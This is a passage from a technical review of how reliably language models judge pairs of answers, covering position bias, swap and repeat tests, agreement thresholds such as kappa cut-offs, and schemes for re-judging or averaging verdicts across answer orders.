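Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in *LLMAdBench* show how frequent ties can make a judge's swap error misleadingly low. When asked which version kept the answer more helpful, it judged 91% of unlabelled pairs a tie, and its swap error was only 12%. When asked for its overall preference, it judged 2% a tie, and its swap error was 33%.

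Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement much further by changing the procedure as well. The judge first wrote an analysis of each summary on its own, then compared the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, with ties allowed. Total disagreement fell to 11–36%, the lowest in their experiment for every judge and layout when judging by criterion. Most of the consistency came from ties. Judges declared a tie in both orders on 51–67% of these comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9–29%. When GPT-4o-mini picked a winner in both orders, it reversed its choice about half the time. A developer who needs a fixed number of labels would have to judge several times as many pairs.

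### Why the order matters

The most common explanation is that a judge falls back on position when it can't tell which answer is better. Shi and colleagues' results on quality support this, subject to the problem with their formula. Zarei and colleagues favour the same explanation, but their main evidence for it is weak. They thought flipped pairs might be more alike than consistent ones, but the average similarity was almost the same (0.876 for flipped pairs and 0.868 for the rest). They argue that all their summaries were so alike that any pair could trigger the fallback. That is possible, but the result would look the same if flips had nothing to do with how hard the comparison was.

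Their results by criterion fit the explanation better. With the written analyses and ties allowed, median disagreement was 42.7% on informativeness and 4.0% on fluency. Deciding which summary keeps the more important facts is hard, so a judge might well rely on position when comparing informativeness. On fluency, judges usually found two well-written summaries equal and declared a tie, which also lowers disagreement.

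In Chen and colleagues' creative-writing results, human annotators could see a difference between the texts, and Kimi-K2.6 was consistent on almost nine pairs in ten, but GPT-4o-mini followed position on most pairs. If judges fall back on position when a pair is hard to decide, how hard it has to be depends heavily on the judge, and pairs that look easy to people may not be easy for the model.

Zarei and colleagues' experiment with the position of the article gives the clearest evidence of a cause. They kept the judges and summaries the same and changed only the layout. The table shows how often a judge picked the same slot in both orders, with no ties allowed:

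| Judge | Article last: first slot | Article last: second slot | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.2% | 25.5% | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.2% | 35.8% | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.4% | 40.2% | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 11.3% | 12.3% | 19.3% | 5.9% |

In seven of the eight settings, judges favoured the summary next to the article, which is the second summary when the article comes last and the first when it comes first. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. It still favoured the second summary, but by 7 points, down from 26 with the article last. It was the only judge to prefer the second summary in both layouts, as a judge that simply favoured the last summary it read would.

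This experiment shows that layout can cause position bias, but not why being next to the article helps a summary. It also can't explain the bias in tasks without a source text, such as creative writing. It covers only four judges and science articles from one newspaper, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

The order of the answers may also matter because of how language models process text. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, and that their attention mechanism favours earlier positions. But a fixed preference for early or late text can't by itself explain why DeepSeek-V3.1's position bias changed direction when the article moved, or why GPT-4o-mini's did when a tie option was added to the prompt.

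Length has the least support as an explanation. Shi and colleagues found almost no effect, though they tested mostly short answers. Chen and colleagues' medical reviews were about twice as long as their creative texts, and five of the eight judge setups flipped more often on the reviews, while three flipped less often. Kimi-K2.6's flip rate rose from 10.6% on the creative texts to 23.3% on the reviews, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 78.7% to 48.9%. The two tasks differ in much more than length, so these figures don't rule out an effect, but length clearly didn't make GPT-4o-mini so unreliable on the creative texts.

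More reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off. It flipped more often with reasoning on, at 21.3% versus 16.0% on creative writing and 37.8% versus 21.1% on the reviews. Some of the increase could be variation between repeated calls, because they made only one call in each order.

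## Audits against human labels, and the thresholds drawn from them

Repeat tests and swap tests compare a judge only with itself, so they miss every verdict that is wrong in both orders. Researchers need outside labels to find those errors. In the largest audit of this kind, Norman and colleagues measured repeat noise, order effects and agreement with outside labels for the same set of judges, and wrote a checklist for developers that includes a numerical cut-off for position bias. Most of the other cut-offs in use are decades older and come from medicine and content analysis, in which human readers sort texts into categories.

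### Twenty-one judges and three kinds of label

The three benchmarks in the audit define a correct verdict differently. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which human experts chose the answer they preferred or declared a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The audit ran all 21 judges on all three benchmarks, and also tested 17 of them with repeated calls and swapped answer order on MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

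The newest judges date from March 2026, and most ran with their built-in reasoning switched off. Two Gemini Pro models had a limit of 128 reasoning tokens, and the researchers list no restriction for GPT-OSS-120b or MiniMax M2.7. The results may not apply to judges that reason at length.

The median swap flip rate was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on JudgeBench. The table shows eight of the judges, with MT-Bench results in the first three numeric columns and JudgeBench results in the last two.

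| Judge | Repeat disagreement | Swap flip rate | First-slot index | Swap flip rate, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 0.004 | 2.2% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 3.5% | 0.038 | 2.0% | 0.84 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 0.020 | 15.6% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 0.125 | 21.9% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.1% | 13.7% | 0.013 | 19.6% | 0.37 |
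| GPT-4o-mini | 4.1% | 12.7% | 0.047 | 38.0% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 0.192 | 36.7% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6% | 7.7% | 0.057 | 25.3% | 0.28 |

Repeat disagreement here is one minus the published repeatability. The paper describes repeatability as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, but the numbers fit plain agreement between runs. For judges with three runs, repeat disagreement is almost exactly twice the repeat flip rate, as it should be without that correction.

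Qwen 3 8B and GPT-5.4-mini both look unreliable on MT-Bench when the answer order is swapped, but for different reasons. Subtracting repeat disagreement leaves an order effect of 18 points for Qwen and less than 3 for GPT-5.4-mini, whose inconsistency is mostly unrelated to order. Claude Opus 4.6 has slightly fewer swap flips than repeat disagreements. That should not happen on average if both rates are measured the same way, so ties may be counted differently in each.

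Judging by the published figures, a developer choosing between judges without human labels learns far more about their correctness from swapping the answers than from repeating the question. On JudgeBench, ranking the 17 judges from fewest to most swap flips gives nearly the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest kappa, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For repeatability, the correlation with kappa is only 0.37, which could be chance with so few judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation for swap flips is 0.83. Part of the swap-flip correlation is inevitable, because if one answer is correct, every reversal includes a wrong verdict.

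Swapping the order of the answers reveals only some of a judge's errors. GPT-5.4-mini disagreed with the JudgeBench labels on about 30% of pairs. It reversed its verdict on 19.6% of pairs, and one of the two verdicts in each reversal must be wrong, so reversals account for errors in 9.8% of all verdicts. The other 20% or so must be errors that it makes in both orders. By the same rough calculation, which ignores ties, a swap test exposes about half of Qwen's errors and a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's. Opus makes far fewer errors than Qwen, but the test misses a larger share of them.

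A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. MT-Bench separates the judges poorly, with kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. A developer who wants labels for mathematics or code could easily pick the wrong judge by relying on MT-Bench results.

### Two results that ties may explain

Norman and colleagues found a wide gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, which is probably explained more by the treatment of ties than by chance agreement. Their RewardBench results support this. On RewardBench, one answer always wins and chance agreement is one half, and every judge's kappa is within 0.05 of the value calculated from its raw agreement using the definition of kappa. The recommendation to report kappa is still sound.

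The first-slot index has a similar problem. Without ties, it cannot exceed half the swap flip rate, because a consistent pair gives each slot one win. Llama 3.3 70B's index of 0.057 exceeds half its flip rate of 0.077, and the same is true of nine of the 17 judges. For four of them, including Qwen 3 8B, the index exceeds the full flip rate.

Ties could produce this if the researchers counted them as verdicts that the first slot didn't win. In that case, at least a fifth of Qwen's verdicts were ties, and its favoured slot won at most 62% of the decided ones, not the 69% that the index implies when ties are ignored. Alternatively, the index and the flip rate may differ because they come from separate runs. Qwen's swap flip rate on MT-Bench is still the highest of the 17, so the finding that it combines high repeatability with strong order effects doesn't depend on the index.

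### A minimum protocol and its cut-off

From these results, Norman and colleagues derive a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" with five steps:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the first-slot index.
3. Measure repeatability over at least three runs at temperature zero, with response caching disabled.
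4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
5. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, check that the first-slot index is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The first four steps require few resources and are well supported by the audit, but they set no minimum for kappa, so a judge can complete them with any result. The fifth step sets the only pass mark, which is weak.

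Without ties, an index of 0.10 means a swap flip rate of at least 20%, but a judge can have an index of zero at any flip rate because opposite flips cancel. MiniMax M2.7, for example, has an index of only 0.020 with a swap flip rate of 18.1%. Another gap is that the index is checked only when repeatability is high enough, so a judge with repeatability of 0.94 and an index of 0.15 is never checked. GPT-4o-mini is checked on MT-Bench, with repeatability of 0.959, and passes with an index of 0.047, but it reverses 38% of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

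The paper does not justify 0.95 or 0.10 by the consequences of a judge's errors. Both numbers first appear in a hypothesis that at least one judge would exceed them. The researchers wrote it down before testing the newest models, but after running the repeat and swap tests on the first group, which included Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only two judges that exceed both numbers. The cut-off therefore describes two judges already in the data, and the newer models' results did not confirm it. Like Yagubyan's 20% flag for uncertain items, it is a round number that a developer can use as a warning sign but not as proof of quality.

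### Where 0.80 and 0.667 come from

Many researchers accept labels if kappa or a similar measure reaches 0.80, and tolerate values down to 0.667. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the higher figure to a 1980 textbook by Klaus Krippendorff, a content analyst. Krippendorff had observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when the coding had a reliability below 0.8. The threshold was therefore useful to researchers looking for such correlations, for example between the tone of news reports and their topic.

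Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged computational linguists to adopt the methods of content analysis, including kappa, because their own measures were hard to interpret or compare. Linguists also adopted its rule-of-thumb cut-off, although they mostly used the labels for a different purpose, to train and test classifiers. The advice for content analysts has changed little. A software manual, ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, reports Krippendorff's 2019 recommendation to accept 0.800 in most cases and never to accept data below 0.667.

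Reidsma and Carletta tested whether 0.8 is a meaningful threshold for machine learning. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels in five categories and corrupted the labels to different degrees. Then they trained a neural network on 2,000 items with corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

With random errors, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, even at low kappa, because the errors contained no pattern for it to learn. When the simulated coders overused one category, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test scores were inflated because the test labels contained the same bias. Where the real relationship between items and labels was very strong, the inflated scores appeared below a kappa of about 0.55. Where it was weak, they could appear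 even above 0.8.

For preference labels, the kind of disagreement therefore matters as much as the amount. If a developer randomises the order of the answers, errors caused by position favour either answer by chance and should act much like random noise. If one model's answers always come first, the same position bias systematically favours or penalises that model. A preference for long answers is systematic whatever the order. Two judges can have the same kappa but differ in how much of their error is systematic, and no cut-off on kappa will separate them.

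Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether their labels are related. This test does not work when ties are not allowed, because two raters who disagree about a pair always give opposite verdicts. A developer can instead test whether the judge, when it disagrees with people, tends to pick longer answers, one model's answers or the answer in the first slot.

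### Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial"

Many papers describe a kappa of 0.5 as "moderate" agreement and 0.7 as "substantial", terms that come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Its example was two neurologists who reviewed the records of patients with suspected multiple sclerosis. They chose the same one of four diagnoses for 43% of the 149 patients from Winnipeg, a kappa of 0.21. To describe such values consistently, Landis and Koch divided the scale above zero into five equal bands, from "slight" to "almost perfect". They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example.

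A later scale by the statistician Douglas Altman keeps the same boundaries but changes some of the labels, so a kappa of 0.15 is "slight" agreement for Landis and Koch but "poor" for Altman. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, which prints the two scales side by side, adds that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment. The bands are conventions, as the people who proposed them acknowledged.

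Whether most of the 21 judges meet the cut-offs depends on which benchmark a developer chooses. On MT-Bench, no judge reaches even the lower cut-off of 0.667. On JudgeBench, six reach 0.667, and two of those reach 0.80. On RewardBench, 19 reach 0.667 and 14 reach 0.80.

Human experts would also miss a kappa threshold of 0.80 on MT-Bench. They agreed with one another 63% of the time, ties included, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is one third. To reach 0.80 against labels like these, a judge would have to agree with the experts more than they agreed with one another.

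### Testing a judge as a substitute annotator

An audit can test whether the judge does as well as another human annotator would, instead of applying a fixed cut-off. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a statistical procedure for this that needs only a modest set of human labels. In trials with six models on ten collections of language and image tasks, models could sometimes replace human annotators, depending on the model and the prompt.

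The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, but large projects rarely divide the work that way. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with several human labels for each, and measures how well the people agree. It then replaces one person's label on each item with the judge's and measures agreement again. The judge passes if the mixed panels agree no worse than the all-human ones, within the test's statistical margin. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the set-ups with real data, and the result depended most on the task.

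This threshold is the easiest to defend of those discussed here because it adjusts to how hard the task is for people. But where annotators hardly agree, a judge can pass and still supply very noisy labels. The comparison also doesn't separate position errors from other disagreements, so a developer would still need to run a swap test. And it requires several human labels per item, while many preference sets have only one.

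### Do contradictions on close pairs matter?

The cut-offs above treat all pairs alike. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that this makes judges look worse than they are, because most contradictions occur on pairs of nearly equal quality, and these contradictions hardly affect a ranking.

Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap in strength between two texts, Δ, is the log odds that the stronger one wins. When Δ = 0.2, the texts' chances of winning are 55% and 45%, so a flipped verdict is barely evidence of anything. When Δ = 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so a flip is probably a real error. A swap flip rate counts both flips equally.

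In a simulation, Brocai and Becker created judges that agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where their errors fell. Those that made more of their errors on widely separated pairs recovered a much worse ranking.

They then had six small models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. They took the true rankings from human ratings. The table shows how often three of the models picked the same school text in both orders, and how well the ranking from each model's verdicts correlated with the teachers' ranking.

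| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Widest quarter | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B reversed itself on 78% of pairs, and every reversal favoured the first slot. Its ranking was still about as good as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which reversed itself on 22%. GPT-5.4-mini was hardly more consistent than nano overall but produced a clearly better ranking. Across the six judges and both sets of texts, consistency on the widest quarter of pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking quality, while overall consistency correlated at 0.56, which was not statistically significant. These correlations rest on 12 data points from small models and school writing, so the exact values are uncertain.

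The objection is convincing for rankings but holds only partly for training labels. In a ranking, every text takes part in many comparisons, and a pair whose verdict flips when the order is swapped counts as a tie, so most of the noise averages out.

Consistency on close pairs matters for training because each label stands for one comparison, and a reversed verdict becomes a tie only if the developer adds a step for that. If both answers come from similar models, most of the data may be close pairs. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and the systems under comparison become more alike. However, a wrong label on a close pair teaches the model to prefer an answer that is only slightly worse. For developers who select pairs with a wide gap in quality, as the makers of Olmo 3 did, consistency on wide pairs is the better guide to a judge's quality.

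The larger problem is how a judge decides close pairs. Brocai and Becker consider a judge that gets wide pairs right and settles close ones by length much better than a judge that does the opposite. That is right for a ranking. But in a training set full of close pairs, deciding by length would produce the kind of patterned error that Reidsma and Carletta warn about, and the trained model could learn that longer answers are better. Random flips would do less damage than a consistent but irrelevant rule, even though the rule would give the judge a lower flip rate.

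Norman and colleagues' JudgeBench results point the same way. Those pairs have objectively correct answers, so a flip is hard to excuse as a close call, and the swap flip rate on them followed kappa closely. Brocai and Becker accept that their objection matters less in practice in such settings when the competing answers are well separated. A developer can apply the useful part of their argument by reporting swap flip rates separately for close and well-separated pairs, using human ratings rather than the judge's own scores to measure the gap.

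### Does self-agreement show that a verdict is right?

Developers often treat a verdict as safe if the judge repeats it every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this idea on exam questions. In a graduate course, 53 participants had models from the GPT-4.1 family answer each question 50 times at temperature 1, for 265,000 answers in total. Ding compared the share of answers that matched the most common one (one minus the repeat flip rate) with whether the most common answer was correct.

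The two were only weakly related. On GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions with four options, the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.38. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, they ranged from 0.31 to 0.59. Accidental agreement on a wrong answer is less likely with a thousand possible answers than with four. A pairwise verdict has only two or three possible outcomes, so repeated agreement is probably even weaker evidence, though Ding did not test judges comparing answers.

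GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers but gained the least from this consistency. On GPQA, at least 80% of its answers matched in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases when it reasoned step by step. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result. A few questions may have faulty answer keys, which would inflate these figures.

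Ding also shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions, much as a swap test does with two answers. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in all three orders on 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on only 35%. Both chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of its content, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. Some of their agreement with themselves therefore came from a stable position bias, which fifty identical calls would not have revealed.

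Agreement between different models did not guarantee a correct answer either. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases, about twice the rate expected by chance.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to study why wrong answers agree so often. For each question, they estimated from other runs how strongly the model favoured each wrong option, then simulated independent votes with those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement seen in wrong GPQA results, and 59–78% on AIME. A steady preference for a particular wrong answer can therefore explain most of the false consensus on GPQA. If a judge has such a preference, calling it more times would make its wrong verdict look more certain.

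Self-agreement is still useful for deciding how many calls to make on each item. In Ding's simulation, stopping as soon as a clear majority emerged used 60% fewer calls than always making 50, because the model's eventual answer was already clear by then. The error rate was the same.

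## Re-judging schemes and what each one buys

Extra calls to a judge cost money, so a developer needs to know which errors those calls can remove. For example, a test judge with roughly GPT-5.4-mini's record on JudgeBench gives the wrong verdict on 30% of calls and reverses its verdict on 20% of pairs when the answers are swapped. Of the 30 points of error, 10 come from these reversals and 20 come from pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders, which most re-judging schemes cannot correct.

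### Majority vote in one order

The simplest scheme is to send the identical request an odd number of times and take the most common verdict. If one call returns the judge's usual verdict 80% of the time, and the calls are independent, a majority of three returns it with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

With five calls the figure is 94.2%. Voting helps much less on less stable pairs. If one call gives the usual verdict 60% of the time, a majority of three calls gives it 64.8% of the time and a majority of five 68.3%. A few such pairs can lower the average, which helps explain why Yagubyan's judges needed 11 votes to match their 50-call majority 95% of the time.

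If a judge usually gets a comparison wrong, majority voting makes the wrong verdict more likely. For example, if the judge picks the better answer on only 40% of calls, a majority vote over five calls picks it 32% of the time.

Voting in one order also strengthens position bias. In the earlier example, X wins 90% of calls when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. With five-vote majorities, X wins 99% of the time when X comes first, and Y wins 84% of the time when Y comes first. The two orders produce different winners 66% of the time with one call each and 83% of the time with five votes each. Voting removes noise that sometimes hid the order effect, so the label depends even more on which order the developer used.

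Calling a deterministic judge five times with the same prompt costs five times as much and returns the same verdict. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, repeated 100 comparisons with each of four small open judges under greedy decoding, and no verdict changed. Swapping the order of the two answers changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the judge. For judges like these, the second call should always use the other order.

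### Swap-and-keep

Under swap-and-keep, the developer makes one call in each order and keeps the label only if the same answer wins both times. Of 100 pairs, the test judge keeps 80, and 20 of those labels are wrong. The error rate falls from 30% to 25%. In general, if e is the error rate per call over both orders and s is the swap flip rate, then

error among kept labels = (e − s/2) / (1 − s)

The numerator is the share of pairs on which the judge is wrong both times, and the denominator is the share it keeps. The result is lower than e whenever e is below one half, so the filter improves any judge that does better than chance, but only slightly if the judge rarely flips. Claude Opus 4.6's figures on JudgeBench, ignoring ties, imply that filtering lowers its error rate from about 6% to about 5%.

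Shaik and colleagues measured this directly on 534 JudgeBench pairs. Their judges, three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, flipped their verdicts on 31.5–50.4% of pairs. The verdict from the first order matched the reference label on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict did not flip and 47–51% of those where it did.

Accuracy on flipping pairs is close to 50% almost by construction, because the judge must be right in one order and wrong in the other. Accuracy on the surviving pairs implies that 31–40% of the labels a developer kept would be wrong. With a flip rate of 40% and accuracies of 65% on surviving pairs and 49% on flipping pairs, all within the reported ranges, a single call would be right 58.6% of the time. The filter would raise this to 65%, but it would double the number of calls and discard 40% of the pairs. These are small judges on a hard benchmark,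 and Shaik and colleagues allowed them only brief reasoning, so stronger judges should leave fewer errors.

Swap-and-keep also removes some repeat noise. If order has no effect on a pair and each call gives the usual verdict 80% of the time, two calls agree 68% of the time, and the verdict they agree on is the usual one 94.1% of the time (0.64/0.68). That is about as reliable as a majority vote of five calls. Swap-and-keep uses about 2.9 calls per kept label instead of five, so it is more efficient than voting when unlabelled pairs are plentiful.

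Some order-dependent pairs pass by chance. For the pair with probabilities of 90% and 30%, the same answer wins both calls 34% of the time. Making two calls in each order and requiring all four to agree cuts this to 8%.

The filter's main drawback is lost data. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five judges that compare edited images. Qwen3.5 changed its decision on 60.9% of pairs after a swap, so the filter would keep at most 39% of its pairs. When the question was simply repeated, it changed its decision on 10.5%. They write that the rule "filters rather than resolves this instability".

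They also describe a lenient variant for judges that are allowed to call ties. If the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other, the developer keeps the winner. For GPT-5-mini's comparisons of news summaries, with the article placed first, this would raise the share of usable pairs from 48% to 75%. But each added label relies on a single verdict, and the judge found no difference in the other order.

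### Counting a conflict as a tie

MT-Bench uses the same two calls but keeps every pair. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and a conflict counts as a tie. Zheng and colleagues call this the conservative approach. Their "more aggressive" alternative is to call the judge once per pair with the answers in random order, which suits rankings better than training labels.

On a leaderboard, a tie can count as half a win for each model, so the pair still contributes. DPO's usual format doesn't allow ties. The developer can drop the pair, which turns the rule back into swap-and-keep, or store a label of one half, which trains a reward model to give the two answers equal scores. Equal scores are appropriate if the answers are equally good, but on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is correct, all 20 of the test judge's ties would be false.

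Ties can also lead to contradictions, as when a judge ties X with Y and Y with Z but prefers X to Z. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for these contradictions and for cycles of preferences in sets of four answers. Under the conflict-is-a-tie rule, they found at least one such inconsistency in 7.2% of sets for Llama 3.1 70B and 32.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the inconsistencies involved ties.

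Changing the prompt may remove some conflicts without extra calls. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in their prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, while GPT-4's barely changed. Much of Claude-v1's apparent position bias had been a preference for the name "Assistant A".

### Averaging the two orders

A judge that picks X in one order and Y in the other may give X a probability near 1 the first time and Y a probability just above one half the second. Both rules above ignore that difference. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used it in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where they trained models on preferences from Google's PaLM 2. They labelled the two answers "1" and "2", recorded the probability the judge gave each label, repeated the call with the answers reversed, and averaged each answer's probability across the two orders.

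If X wins with probability 0.9 when it stands first and 0.3 when it stands second, the average is 0.6. Lee and colleagues kept this number as a soft label and trained the reward model with the loss

−0.6 log σ(r_X − r_Y) − 0.4 log σ(r_Y − r_X)

With a soft label of 0.6 for X, the loss is smallest when σ(r_X − r_Y) = 0.6, a score difference of about 0.41. A hard label for X would push the difference upwards without limit. The soft label therefore keeps the pair in the training set but gives it little influence.

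Averaging probabilities does not remove the order effect completely. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models the log odds that X wins as s + b when X comes first and s − b when it comes second, where s is the judge's preference and b its position bias. Averaging the log odds gives exactly s, while averaging the probabilities gives a value closer to one half than the probability s implies. In the example, the log odds are 2.20 and −0.85, and their average corresponds to a probability of 0.66, compared with 0.60 from averaging the probabilities. Under this model both averages always choose the same winner, so the difference matters only to a developer who uses soft labels.

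### Using the whole verdict distribution

The argument for averaging also applies to single calls. Greedy decoding keeps only the judge's most probable answer and discards the probabilities of the others. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, give an example in which a judge scores two short stories separately from 1 to 5. The most probable score is 5 for both stories, so they tie under greedy decoding. Their probability-weighted average scores are 3.84 and 3.31, which ranks the first story higher.

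Across four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, the mean was more accurate than the top answer in 92 of 120 cases. The mean also showed preferences that the printed scores did not. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately on a nine-point scale, without written reasoning, its top scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean chose the preferred answer in 72% of those ties. Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of pairs, and its mean was right on 69% of them.

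For direct comparisons, it matters when the developer combines the results from the two orders. The developer can take the top verdict in each order and count a conflict as a tie, or add the probabilities from both orders and then choose a winner from the total. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding the probabilities first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench.

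All of this gain comes from pairs where the two calls disagreed. Ties earn half a point in this scoring, so the combined probabilities must have resolved at least about two-thirds of the RewardBench conflicts correctly. A judge that seldom contradicts itself gains less. Using the combined probabilities raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench by less than one point.

Choosing a hard winner on every conflict can also increase error. The squared error of Llama's RewardBench predictions rose from 0.240 to 0.265 when Wang, Zhang and Choi took the top verdict of the combined distribution, because this assigned full confidence to predictions on pairs where the judge's confidence was lower. When they kept the mean as a number between the two extremes, the error was 0.207–0.222. This favours soft labels like those of Lee and colleagues over a forced choice.

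*TrustJudge* extends the idea to judges that can declare a tie. It adds the probabilities of each outcome over the two orders and picks the largest total:

| | X wins | Tie | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X shown first | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Y shown first | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.15 |

The top verdicts conflict here, so MT-Bench's rule would record a tie. Y wins on the totals because the judge's confidence was much higher for Y than for X. In the experiments, using totals cut the share of four-answer sets with a contradiction from 7.2% to 1.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o.

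Those reductions overstate the improvement in judgment. Most of the contradictions involved ties, and a sum of probabilities rarely produces a tie, so many contradictions would disappear even if the method chose winners poorly. Agreement with the reference verdicts is a better test, and it rose by 6.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 2.8 for GPT-4o and 1.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. This measure also favours the new method somewhat, because a tie counts as fully wrong whenever the reference verdict is a win for one side.

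The same paper also tests resolving conflicts by taking the verdict from whichever order gives the text a lower perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under the model). This method left more contradictions than adding probabilities did for three of the four judges compared.

All these methods need a service that returns token probabilities, and those probabilities are less informative if the judge reasons in writing before its verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on RewardBench was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it. With written reasoning, the developer can't detect instability in the explanation from the probabilities and has to sample several explanations to find it.

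Leaving out the reasoning made the mean more accurate in 30 of 40 cases when the judges scored answers, but usually made it less accurate when they named the better answer directly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, although GPT-4o's rose from 88.6% to 90.5%.

### Repeating only when the orders disagree

A developer without access to probabilities can estimate them by repeating the comparison in both orders and counting votes. If X wins 90% of calls in one order and 30% in the other, it wins 60% of a balanced set of calls. Lee and colleagues would have computed the same figure from two calls, using the probabilities. However, a fixed number of repeats wastes calls on easy pairs.

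Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, call the judge once in each order and repeat this pair of calls until one answer has more wins or they have made 24 calls. For example, in the first two rounds X might win both calls in one order and Y both calls in the other, for a score of 2–2. If X then wins both calls in the third round, it leads 4–2 and gets the label.

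A two-vote lead after six calls is stronger evidence than it may seem because of a regularity in the data. The researchers made 12 calls in each order with three unnamed models on five datasets. On 93.7–99.3% of pairs, the verdict never changed in at least one of the two orders. They suggest that this is the order in which the judge's preference and its position bias favor the same answer. In the other order, they favor different answers, and the verdict may vary between calls. If one order always gives X and the other gives X even once, X will lead in the final count.

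The rule matched the accuracy of 24 fixed calls. It needed an average of 3.1–4.8 calls per pair for search results and 3.3–9.4 for four published DPO datasets. The 9.4 average came from a model that often chose the same slot on every call, so those pairs stayed deadlocked until they reached the limit.

To give up on such pairs sooner, Vardasbi and colleagues asked the judge to state its confidence. They repeated 10% of the pairs in full to learn how stated confidence relates to the final vote, then used that relation to set a limit for each remaining pair. This reduced the average number of calls to 2.4–2.9 for search results and 2.6–4.7 for the DPO datasets, but slightly lowered accuracy.

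The experiments ran at temperature 0.1 so that repeated calls could differ. With a fully deterministic judge, a conflict in the first round would recur in every round, and the developer would make all 24 calls to reach a tie that was already certain after two. Adaptive repetition therefore suits noisy judges, but even with them it only finds the answer that wins more often over both orders, which can still be the wrong answer.

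### Predicting a flip from one call

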